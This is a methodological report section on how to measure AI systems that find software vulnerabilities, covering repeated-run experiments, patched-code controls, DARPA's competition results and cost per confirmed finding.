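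Duplicates do have one use, because the overlap between two finders gives a rough idea of how many flaws exist. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. If one team finds $a$ flaws, another finds $b$, and $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100, so the first team's recall would be about 60%. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same model would probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimated total too low and the recall too high. Maintainers could still use the method to calculate a rough minimum for the total, but only if they record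 which finding each duplicate repeats.

### What recipients can't see

Maintainers can count the reports they reject, but they don't know how many runs the finder made or how many candidates it discarded. Ten correct reports look the same in their records whether the finder had ten candidates or ten thousand.

Recipients often don't know which system found the bug either. Stenberg writes that reporters rarely name the model they used, and that the curl team doesn't really care. In October 2026 he said that all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Liu and colleagues looked for evidence of AI use in public discussions and found it in only 11% of bug reports from September. They included every type of bug, not only vulnerabilities, and their method misses people who used AI without mentioning it or arousing suspicion. Readers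 therefore can't credit a maintainer's overall confirmation rate to a particular model unless the finder says which reports came from it.

The projects that publish figures may also be unusual. HackerOne told Stenberg that curl had received more reports and more noise over the previous year than comparable open-source programmes. Reports to Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly, while curl's had risen sharply. curl's rate of under 5% in 2025 was therefore probably worse than the average project's. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 100 of their 101 projects at random from a list of popular ones, but they used public discussions, and many projects handle security reports in private.

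Some reports never enter the records because the recipient has stopped accepting them. During curl's July break, Stenberg ignored the one vulnerability report he remembers receiving at his private email address. Liu and colleagues note that HackerOne and Google have also suspended some of their vulnerability reporting channels. A programme's figures can fall to zero during a suspension even though people are still finding flaws.

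## Experiments that count every run

If researchers already know where a flaw is, they can measure how many runs a model takes to find it, which maintainers' records can't show. They run the model on the same code many times and classify every answer as a hit, a miss or a false alarm.

### A hundred runs on one Linux flaw

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an early test of this kind. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. During login, ksmbd can free the memory that holds a user's details while other code is still using it, a mistake known as a use-after-free.

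Heelan gave o3, then a new OpenAI model, about 3,300 lines of code. He told it to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm, and he ran the request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and raised false alarms in 28. These figures add up to 102, so either one figure is slightly off or he counted some runs twice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

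If Heelan had reported only the successes, o3 and Sonnet 3.7 would look the same, since both found the flaw. The full counts let readers see that o3 was right only 8 of the 36 times it reported a bug (about 22%). They also let readers check how uncertain the comparison is. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

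He then gave o3 more of the program, about 12,000 lines, and it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. At that rate, a team would need about 69 runs, instead of 9, for a 50% chance of finding the flaw.

While reading the output of those 100 runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, in the code for logging off. His title refers to this second flaw. He puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50.

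Even the 8% depended on Heelan's knowledge of the flaw. He included functions up to three calls deep because understanding the flaw required that depth, and someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't know how deep to go. o3 is several generations old, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Eight runs per model in 2026

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) applies a similar design to newer models. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, chose two flaws that Anthropic had publicised with Mythos Preview, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD. It gave five other models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the vulnerable function. It ran each model eight times per condition.

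For each model, the table shows how many of the eight runs had a main finding that was in the right function and included at least part of the cause.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 7 |
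| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs with the whole file and in about 55 of 80 with the function alone. The table leaves out near misses. With the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven of eight runs, but named a different bug first. A reviewer who checked every finding, not just the first, would have caught the flaw.

Because Semgrep published every run, readers can check its conclusions. Its text reports no DeepSeek successes on the FreeBSD function, but its tables show two or three. Semgrep also concludes that none of the models found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". That is true only under a strict definition of finding a flaw, because GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD function and part of the cause in two runs.

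Eight runs are too few to show that a model can't find a vulnerability, because a model that succeeds in 31% of runs would still fail all eight about 5% of the time. Anthropic found the OpenBSD vulnerability in a campaign of a thousand runs, using agents that could run the program to test their guesses, whereas Semgrep describes only a simple prompt. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, so its results don't show how much better that model would have done under the same conditions.

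### Coding agents on real web applications

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes an earlier experiment, a search for unknown flaws in 11 open-source web applications with more than 800,000 lines of Python in total. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex, using o4-mini, searched each application once for each of six types of flaw. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings, and the table gives the number they judged real.

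| Type of flaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching other users' data by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Bypassing login or permission checks | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Reading files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Making the server send requests for an attacker | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Running a script in other users' browsers | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
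| Inserting commands into a database query | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| All types | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Codex had the higher overall precision but found fewer than half as many real flaws as Claude Code. A single precision figure for either tool would hide large differences between types of flaw, and the figure for one type can hide equally large differences between applications. Ten of the 13 real flaws behind Claude Code's 22% in the first row came from one application, where all ten of its reports were right. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 reports were right, or 6%.

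Semgrep also repeated the search for flaws of the first type, with three identical Claude Code runs on each of three applications. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. A developer could have truthfully published any of the three numbers. Semgrep doesn't say how many of the extra findings were real, so the third run may have found more flaws or just raised more false alarms.

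Semgrep suspects, but didn't test, that results vary because an agent has to compress what it has read when a program is too large for its working memory, and loses different details each time. Whatever the cause, a tracking system that marks a flaw as fixed when it disappears from the next scan will make mistakes with such a tool.

The main Claude Code runs cost $114, or about $2.50 per real flaw, not counting the cost of reviewing 330 reports. The recall is unknown, as with any search of real software.

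### Planted flaws in DARPA's competition

Researchers can measure recall if they plant the flaws themselves. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, experts wrote the planted flaws by hand to resemble real ones and inserted them into real open-source programs.

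According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the final round had 70 planted flaws in 54 million lines of code. The teams found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

The 54 is the combined total for all the teams, so no single system can have found more than 77%. However, DARPA says on its results page that the teams identified 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". These percentages probably come from dividing 54 and 43 by 63, the number of challenges that *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, by the US health research agency ARPA-H, counts in the final. If so, DARPA has described the second percentage wrongly, since 43 is 80% of the 54 identified flaws. In a discussion of the results, DARPA staff also gave 70 as the number of planted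 flaws, so 77% seems the better estimate of recall.

DARPA compares the 86% with 37% in the semifinals a year earlier. The semifinals used 5 code repositories and the final used 28, so part of the increase could come from the different tasks, though the systems may well have improved a great deal.

The published cost of about $152 is per successful task, and one flaw can involve several tasks. A team could succeed by proving that a flaw exists, repairing it, assessing a scanner's report about it or submitting a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each. Dividing the spending by the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. That is too high for a single system, because the spending covers several teams searching the same code, but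 it shows why DARPA's comparison of the $152 with bug bounties, which are paid per flaw, is misleading.

### Open models against a static analyser

Another way to estimate recall is to use an existing tool's findings as the reference. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open models, gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, with Bandit on 224 files from three Python projects. Bandit is a static analyser, a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it.

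Yohn and colleagues measure recall as the share of Bandit's medium- and high-severity findings that a model also reported. It never exceeded 25%. In one project Bandit had four such findings, so the 25% is a single match. In another it had 37, and the best model matched one. In the third it had none, so recall can't be calculated, but the results table shows 0% for all three models.

Yohn and colleagues treated Bandit's findings as correct, so a model lost points for ignoring Bandit's false alarms and gained none for finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed. They noticed several cases where Bandit may have missed a real flaw. They give two ranges for the false-positive rate, 49% to 90% in the text and 14% to 89% in the table. Their definition of the rate covers only findings that Bandit hadn't flagged, so neither range is one minus precision.

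The models were unreliable. They often gave locations that didn't exist, and their mistakes included treating a standard constant for "Monday" as a secret password. But each model had only one run per project, and all three were small enough to run on a gaming laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind the 2026 announcements.

### The patched-code control

A model that calls all code vulnerable would detect every known flaw. Researchers can identify such a model with a patched-code control, which tests it on both the vulnerable code and the repaired version. The two may differ by only a line or two. The model passes if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one.

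The start-up AISLE tested eight small models on the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had reported, and all eight detected it. Stanislav Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models had seen only the vulnerable function, which copies data from a network message into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. AISLE added a control at a reader's suggestion, using the repaired function, which includes the check. The reader found that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in that version.

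Fort, AISLE's founder, then gave both versions to six of the models, three times each. They detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. In many of these false alarms, the models claimed that a negative length could get past the new check, although the program doesn't allow negative lengths. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. Fort suggests that his prompt, which asked about vulnerabilities, had encouraged the models to report one.

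Fort repeated the control with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. His *System Over Model* explains that the scanner first has a model describe a file's purpose and inputs, then asks it for flaws, and finally has it review each suspected flaw several times. This time the models received the whole 1,653-line file. Three models were in both tests, with three runs per cell.

| Model | Function: flaw found | Function: repair accepted | File and review: flaw found | File and review: repair accepted |
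|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total of 9 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The second set-up raised fewer false alarms and missed more flaws. With so few runs, the size of both changes is uncertain, and the larger file may have caused some of the misses. Fort also counted a repaired file as a success if the scanner reported nothing related to this flaw, so false alarms about the rest of the file weren't counted.

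Because real flaws are rare, even a low rate of false alarms on clean code can produce more false findings than real ones. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explains in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that the company therefore hides a random string where no attacker should be able to read it, and accepts some types of finding only if an ordinary program confirms that the AI returned the string. But some software deliberately lets users read the file containing the string, so the AI can return it without finding a vulnerability.

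### Putting the search back

The main objection to AISLE's first experiment is that it gave models the relevant function instead of making them search for it. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. Semgrep raised the same objection, and its own results support it: the models it tested did far better when given the function than when given the file. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an independent search, but replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search before asking a model about a particular function.

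To test this, Fort ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using a small OpenAI model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several as real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Nobody had told the model where those bugs were, so the scan answers part of the objection. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were false, or what was in the hundreds he didn't examine.

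*System Over Model, Tested*, by a researcher who writes as clearbluejar, supplies some of the missing numbers. Clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Anthropic reported. A Google model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 157 candidates, and the scanner's review marked 30 of them as valid. Clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which wasn't the flaw Anthropic reported. The model had dismissed that flaw during the scan because of a supposed length check that the code doesn't contain.

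The model missed the flaw in the first scan but detected it in all 17 repeat scans of the same file. The first result alone would have suggested that the model couldn't find it. GPT-OSS-20B also dropped the flaw the first time, when its three reviews conflicted, but kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the review stage.

clearbluejar repeated the scan knowing that the flaw was there. In a search for unknown flaws, nothing would have suggested that this file deserved a second run, and repeating every file would also have produced more false alarms. An extra stage, which asked whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw, cut the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the FreeBSD flaw in five out of five tests, but the author had to supply that finding separately, because the original 30 didn't include it.

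### Known flaws and unknown ones

Experiments with known flaws can overestimate how well a system finds unknown ones. In popular software, earlier searches have removed many of the easy flaws, but nobody has searched for a newly planted one. Some of the 70 flaws DARPA planted may have been easier to find than any others left in the same programs, although an expert can also hide a flaw unusually well.

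The choice of known flaw also affects the result. For a second test of nano-analyzer, Fort picked one of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, because the scanner detected it most reliably. He says so, and expects the scanner to miss many of the others. Without that disclosure, readers would get a much better impression of the scanner.

A model's training data may also have included the answer. Semgrep warns that models were probably trained on the code of popular practice applications and on articles explaining their flaws. In one of these applications, a file's name includes the name of the security challenge. Published CVEs pose the same problem, because a model might recognise a famous flaw without being able to find a similar one elsewhere. AISLE and Semgrep ran their FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests within days of Anthropic's announcement, so the models they tested had probably not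 learned the answers from it, though later models may have.

However, models can misjudge even familiar code. Fort tested more than 25 models on a short Java program from a well-known benchmark that was almost certainly in their training data. The program appears to pass a user's input to a database query, but it discards the input first. Most of the models still classified the program as vulnerable.

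Researchers can reduce both problems by using real software whose flaws they have catalogued themselves. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* describes a benchmark of this kind, which measures precision, recall and the consistency of repeated runs. The measured recall depends on how complete the catalogue is, because the benchmark doesn't count a miss when Semgrep's researchers and the AI both overlook a flaw.

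## Measuring finds against code, effort and cost

Researchers can calculate a system's yield, the number of confirmed findings per unit of code, effort or money, even when recall is unknown. The right unit depends on what the reader wants to compare.

| Confirmed findings per | Useful for comparing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| project | scans of projects of similar size and kind | how much of each project the system examined |
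| thousand lines of code | scans of similar programs of different sizes | how much searching the finds took |
| run | systems whose runs cost about the same | the price of a run |
| dollar | any methods, including fuzzers and people | work that nobody paid for |
| reviewer-hour | how well systems use scarce experts | the cost of the search |

### How much code a scan covers

TitanCA, a system from Singapore Management University and the government technology agency GovTech, has a very low yield per project. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the system had analysed code from more than 127,000 GitHub repositories. Developers of the affected software had confirmed and fixed 203 of the vulnerabilities it found, or about 1.6 per 1,000 repositories.

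"Analysed" means much less here than a full scan, so this doesn't mean that the other repositories are clean or that the system is weak. When developers commit code, TitanCA extracts the changes and examines them function by function. A repository in which developers changed ten functions counts the same as one they rewrote completely, and code that nobody changed may never have gone through the system. The number of functions examined would be a better denominator, but Zhang and colleagues don't give it, nor do they give the number of candidates, the number of reports sent or the cost. They argue that false alarms do more damage in practice than missed flaws, yet they give no precision for the open-source campaign.

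An earlier test of TitanCA's first module, VulCoCo, is better documented. Programmers often reuse each other's code, so VulCoCo searches for functions that resemble a known vulnerable one, then uses a language model to check whether each match still contains the flaw. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team sent 400 proposed fixes to 284 projects. By June 2025 the projects had merged 75 of them, and 15 CVEs had followed.

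Dividing 75 by 284 gives 264 merged fixes per 1,000 projects, but the 284 include only projects that received a proposal. The team began with the 5,000 most popular GitHub projects in each of three programming languages, up to 15,000 in all, then dropped inactive projects and those that rarely merge proposed changes. The yield would be 5 per 1,000 if all 15,000 had passed these filters, or 25 per 1,000 if 3,000 had. Dropping projects that rarely merge proposals also helped produce the 19% acceptance rate (75 of 400), which would probably be lower in other projects. A merged fix is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a CVE, because a maintainer may accept a harmless extra check without agreeing that the old code was dangerous.

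Counting lines instead of projects doesn't solve the problem. RepoAudit is an agent that uses a model to follow dangerous values, such as null pointers, from their source through one function after another to find where they could reach code that can't handle them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepoAudit*, tested it on 15 projects totalling 3.77 million lines, looking for one type of bug in each. It found 40 real bugs, or about 11 per million lines.

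Two parts of the Linux kernel, the network drivers and the sound code, account for 61% of those lines but only two of the bugs. Without them, the yield is 26 bugs per million lines. But the model read almost none of the code in those two parts. Its search of the 1.4 million lines of sound code cost three cents and consisted of one request of about 5,700 tokens (fragments of words), enough for a few hundred lines at most. Its search of a 220,000-line library took 662 requests and cost $18.15. The number of lines in a repository is therefore a poor measure of how many the model examined. OpenAI's Linux search raises a similar problem because its agents audited only about 7% of the kernel. Its yield per line is 14 times higher if the calculation includes only that part.

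### RepoAudit's 78% and 94%

Readers can also form very different impressions of RepoAudit's precision. On the 15 benchmark projects, 40 of its 51 reports were real bugs (78.4%). Guo and colleagues then scanned nine more projects and counted 185 real bugs and about 30 false alarms. Developers had confirmed 95 of the 185 bugs and fixed another 79, for a total of 174 (94%).

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
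|---|---|---|
| 40 of 51 | 78% | precision on the 15 benchmark projects |
| 185 of 215 | 86% | precision on the nine further projects |
| 174 of 215 | 81% | share of all findings there that developers confirmed or fixed |
| 174 of 185 | 94% | share of the real bugs there that developers confirmed or fixed |

The 94% measures how often developers agreed about bugs that had already been judged real. It isn't precision, because its denominator leaves out the false alarms.

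Two of the nine projects, the networking library libuv and the caching program memcached, supplied 155 of the 185 bugs. On the other seven, RepoAudit found 30 real bugs and raised 19 false alarms, a precision of 61%, and developers confirmed or fixed 22 of the 30. Across all nine, the mean was 21 real bugs per project, but the median was five. Nearly all the bugs in libuv were null-pointer errors and nearly all those in memcached were memory leaks, so a few repeated coding habits may explain most of the total.

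The way a team counts repeated mistakes can change any yield. RepoAudit found seven memory leaks in memcached as one of the 15 benchmark projects and 67 in the later scan, although Guo and colleagues list the same number of lines both times. The increase could come from a different version or set-up, or from counting related leaks separately.

RepoAudit cost an average of $2.54 per project and $0.95 per real bug, but Guo and colleagues chose the 15 projects because earlier papers had reported a bug of the right type in each. If only one project in ten contained such bugs and the others cost as much to search, each real bug would cost $9.50. The $0.95 also covers only the use of the model. If an expert paid $100 an hour had spent half an hour checking each of the 51 reports, that would have added $2,550 to the $38 search and raised the cost per real bug to about $65.

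### The price of the OpenBSD flaw

The cost of finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported can be stated in at least three ways. The successful run cost under $50, and all thousand runs together cost under $20,000. If Pesoli and colleagues are right to assume that the runs produced 24 to 48 findings, each finding cost $417 to $833.

Each price measures something different. The $50 is roughly the cost of repeating the successful run for someone who already knew which file to search and was sure the run would succeed again. The middle range is the average cost of a finding of any kind, at one finding per 21 to 42 runs. It would double if half of the findings turned out not to be vulnerabilities. The $20,000 is the cost of finding the famous flaw if the other findings are given no value.

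Even $20,000 could be too low an estimate for finding that particular flaw without knowing where it was. The one successful campaign might have had only a 5% chance of finding it, in which case finding it would take 20 such campaigns on average and cost $400,000. But Carlini and colleagues singled out this flaw because it was the most critical one they found in OpenBSD. If their agents had missed it, another flaw would have taken its place in the announcement. The cost of finding some flaw of that importance is more relevant to a defender, and it is probably much lower than the cost of finding this one again.

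Yield per dollar also depends on when the fixes are counted. Carlini and colleagues' FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000. When they described it, FFmpeg's developers had fixed four of the vulnerabilities it found, including the 16-year-old one, and others were still going through disclosure. That works out to about $2,500 per fix, a figure that would fall with each later fix.

### The cost of a confirmed finding

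Rearranging Pesoli and colleagues' formula for the cost per confirmed finding shows how much depends on the share of candidates that prove real. Let $C_G$ be the cost of the search, $N$ the number of candidates, $\pi$ the share confirmed, $h$ the hours spent checking each candidate and $w$ the hourly wage. Each confirmed finding then costs

$$\frac{C_G + Nhw}{N\pi} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{C_G}{N} + hw\right)$$

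The term in brackets is the cost of producing and checking one candidate. If one candidate in four is real, the team pays for four candidates for each vulnerability it finds.

Suppose a team makes 500 runs, each reading 1.5 million tokens and writing 60,000. Pesoli and colleagues list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so a run costs $9 and all 500 cost $4,500. Renting computers adds $500. The runs produce 100 distinct candidates, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour and a half on each. Of the 100 candidates, 25 prove to be real vulnerabilities.

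| Campaign | Search | Checking | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $5,000 | $15,000 | 25 | $800 |
| Model fees halved | $2,750 | $15,000 | 25 | $710 |
| Share confirmed doubled | $5,000 | $15,000 | 50 | $400 |
| Model at a tenth of the price, 15% confirmed | $950 | $15,000 | 15 | $1,063 |

Checking costs three times as much as searching here, so halving the model fees saves little. The cheapest model has the highest cost per finding. Pesoli and colleagues point out that small, freely available models can lower the cost of the search but still raise the total. A small model could save money, though, if the team used it to filter out false alarms before an expert saw them.

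The invented prices are close to what real campaigns might cost. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the 112 reports Anthropic sent Mozilla about Firefox cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. They guess that the search cost $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Neither company has published its actual costs, so the estimates show only that checking could easily have cost as much as searching.

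The example still leaves out some costs. Pesoli and colleagues include the cost of checking whether an attacker could exploit each vulnerability. If that took four hours for each of the 25 in the example, it would add $10,000, and if only five were exploitable, each of those would have cost $6,000. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, an older cost model for fuzzing, includes the one-time cost of setting up the equipment. Spending $50,000 on building a search system would add $2,000 to the cost of each of the 25 findings, or $200 if the team used the system for ten such campaigns. Microsoft also compares the cost of searching with the cost of not searching, which is mainly the cost of responding to vulnerabilities later, so even an expensive finding can save money.

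### Adding the maintainers' time

Suppose the expert rejects 60 of the 100 candidates and sends the other 40 to maintainers, who accept 25 as vulnerabilities. Each report takes the maintainers six hours in total, within the range Stenberg estimated for curl, and their time is also worth $100 an hour. The other column shows what happens if the team skips the check and sends all 100 candidates.

| | Checked first, 40 reports | Unchecked, 100 reports |
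|---|---|---|
| Search | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expert's checking | $15,000 | – |
| Maintainers' time | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Full cost per accepted vulnerability | $1,760 | $2,600 |
| Finder's cost per accepted vulnerability | $800 | $200 |
| Accepted vulnerabilities per 100 maintainer-hours | 10.4 | 4.2 |

Skipping the check cuts the finder's costs by three quarters but raises total costs by almost half. The finder could truthfully advertise a cost of $200 per vulnerability, because it doesn't pay for the maintainers' hours. Many maintainers are volunteers, so those hours may not appear in anyone's accounts.

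Maintainers can often dismiss the worst of the unchecked reports quickly, so six hours is probably too much for those. Skipping the check saves $15,000 but sends maintainers 60 more bad reports, so it raises the total cost only if they spend more than two and a half hours on each.

Pesoli and colleagues' formula for this step needs a correction because it counts maintainers' time only for accepted findings, although the paper warns that false alarms use up scarce expert attention. In the example, it would count 25 reports in both columns. The cost per vulnerability would appear to fall from $1,400 to $800 when the team skips the check, making the option that costs more overall look cheaper. Multiplying the hours by the number of reports sent, accepted or not, avoids the error.

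For open-source software, Pesoli and colleagues would judge a system by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. They want whoever runs the search to pay for the checking and to send a patch with each report. However, a finder could score higher on this measure by withholding complicated flaws and reporting only those that are easy to confirm and fix.

### Different code, different yields

RepoAudit had an easier task than the OpenBSD campaign, so their costs of 95 cents per bug and $417 or more per finding don't show that RepoAudit is over 400 times as efficient. RepoAudit searched for simple kinds of bug, including memory leaks that may be no use to an attacker, in projects that were known to contain them. In the OpenBSD campaign, Carlini and colleagues' agents searched an operating system famous for its security, where other people had removed most of the easy bugs years before.

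Per-line comparisons are unreliable for the same reasons. The Xint scan of OpenSSL found 14 critical vulnerabilities in 600,000 lines, or 23 per million, while Mythos Preview had one confirmed finding in curl's 178,000 lines, or about 6 per million. However, Xint's own researcher confirmed the OpenSSL vulnerabilities, while curl's maintainers judged the Mythos Preview finding. curl had also just fixed hundreds of bugs found with other AI tools.

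Yield also depends on the programming language. A program in C can write past the end of its memory by mistake, while languages such as Java and Python prevent most errors of this kind. A system that is good at finding memory errors will therefore have a lower yield on Python code. Python programs also tend to need fewer lines for the same task, so the same number of flaws gives a higher yield per line.

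The order of the scans can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An older system scans it first and finds 60, which the maintainers fix. A newer system then finds 30 of the remaining 40. The older system found twice as many flaws, but it found 60% of those present, while the newer one found 75% even though the easy ones had already been fixed. If the newer system had scanned first, it would probably have found more than 75 flaws and left very few for the older one.

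A yield that counts every vulnerability equally favours systems that find many minor ones. Calculating it separately for each severity level helps, provided the same party rates all the findings being compared. In the Firefox search with Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic's team searched about 270 files per accepted vulnerability and 430 per high-severity one.

### Diminishing returns

The yield also falls as a search of the same program continues. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they shortened the recorded times, assuming that twice the machines would reach each result in half the time. That ignores the work of coordinating the machines, so the real costs would be higher.

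With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. Finding new bugs is much harder, because each doubling of the machines adds only about the same number of bugs as the previous doubling did. If a doubling adds $b$ bugs, then multiplying the machines by $m$ adds

$$b \log_2 m$$

Across 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, this pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the number of additional vulnerabilities found. Böhme and Falk illustrate the pattern with a company whose 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. The company searches for a month with 100 times as many machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month.

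Reid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, a set of notes on the paper, quotes its comparison of finding bugs with collecting baseball cards. If there are 100 equally common cards, a collector's first card is always new. With half the set collected, getting a new card takes two cards on average, and getting the last missing one takes 100. Bugs are harder to collect because some are far rarer than others.

The average cost of a find can understate what the latest ones cost. In this invented example, a campaign finds ten bugs with its first $1,000 and two more each time its budget doubles.

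| Total spending | Total finds | Average cost per find | Cost of each find since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $100 | – |
| $2,000 | 12 | $167 | $500 |
| $4,000 | 14 | $286 | $1,000 |
| $8,000 | 16 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $16,000 | 18 | $889 | $4,000 |

A developer that stopped after spending $1,000 could report one-ninth the cost per find of a developer that spent $16,000 using the same system on the same program. Budgeting for more finds at the average cost of $889 would also set the budget too low, because the next two will cost $8,000 each.

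These results come from fuzzers, so the exact pattern may not hold for language models, which choose where to look. Most of the campaigns lasted hours, and Böhme and Falk measured nothing close to 250 million machines. But returns from any search will diminish if some flaws are harder to find than others, and language models showed a similar slowdown in repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

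Their pattern also describes a single, unchanging fuzzer. A new method can find flaws that the old one would hardly ever reach, as Mythos Preview did in FFmpeg after years of fuzzing, so its first few finds may be cheap again. A low cost per find soon after a new model appears therefore comes partly from searching first, and later users of the same model shouldn't expect to match it.

### A fair comparison

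*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on security agents and calls the ways researchers assess these systems "often incomparable". Researchers can avoid most of the problems with yields by running two methods on the same version of the same code with the same budget, and having the same people judge the results.

The baseline matters as much as the new system's own figures. According to Anthropic, several Project Glasswing partners said their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. That would be remarkable if their effort had stayed the same, but if a partner had also put ten times as many people and machines on the search, the yield per unit of effort would hardly have changed.

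Comparing two methods on the same version of the code prevents one from getting credit for bugs that are already gone from the version the other searches. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for bugs in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. Some of the bugs they found were already fixed, because the source code Apple publishes lags behind the version on its devices. Those bugs would count in a test of two systems on the published code, but they aren't new discoveries.

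Systems given the same number of runs can still have unequal budgets. In Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points, every model had one run at each. If a run with the new model costs five times as much, the older model could have had five runs at each entry point for the same money. The new model might still do much better, especially at taking complete control of a program.

A fuzzer is a natural baseline because it is cheap and many projects already use one. It tests only the parts of a program that its set-up can reach, so a poor set-up would make an AI system look better by comparison. The budget therefore has to include the human work of setting up the fuzzer. Bajaj and colleagues describe an XNU flaw that is easy to see in the code, where a size check is reversed. To trigger it, a fuzzer would have needed a special set-up that sent many messages of different sizes.

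Bajaj and colleagues' search of the Linux kernel combined the two methods. It produced about 200 distinct crashes and more than 20 CVEs, although Google's fuzzer syzkaller had been testing the kernel continuously since 2016. One of the flaws appears only when two parts of the networking code run at almost exactly the same moment. Fuzzers of this kind concentrate on inputs that reach new code. The inputs that can trigger this flaw reach no new code until the timing is right, so a fuzzer is unlikely to keep trying them. An agent identified related functions and directed the fuzzer towards them. To measure what the agent added, a researcher could run syzkaller for the same machine time with and without that guidance. The costs should also include expert help. When the agent tried to exploit this flaw, a kernel defence blocked it for two days, until a human expert found a way round it.

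Guo and colleagues compared RepoAudit with Infer, a program from Meta that analyses code without running it. Across 15 projects, RepoAudit found 40 real bugs and Infer found seven. But Infer couldn't process seven of the projects, and on the eight that both tools could handle, RepoAudit found 29 bugs and Infer found seven. The results for all 15 projects are useful to a company choosing a tool, because it cares whether the tool will run at all. A researcher who wants to know which tool searches better should use the eight shared projects.

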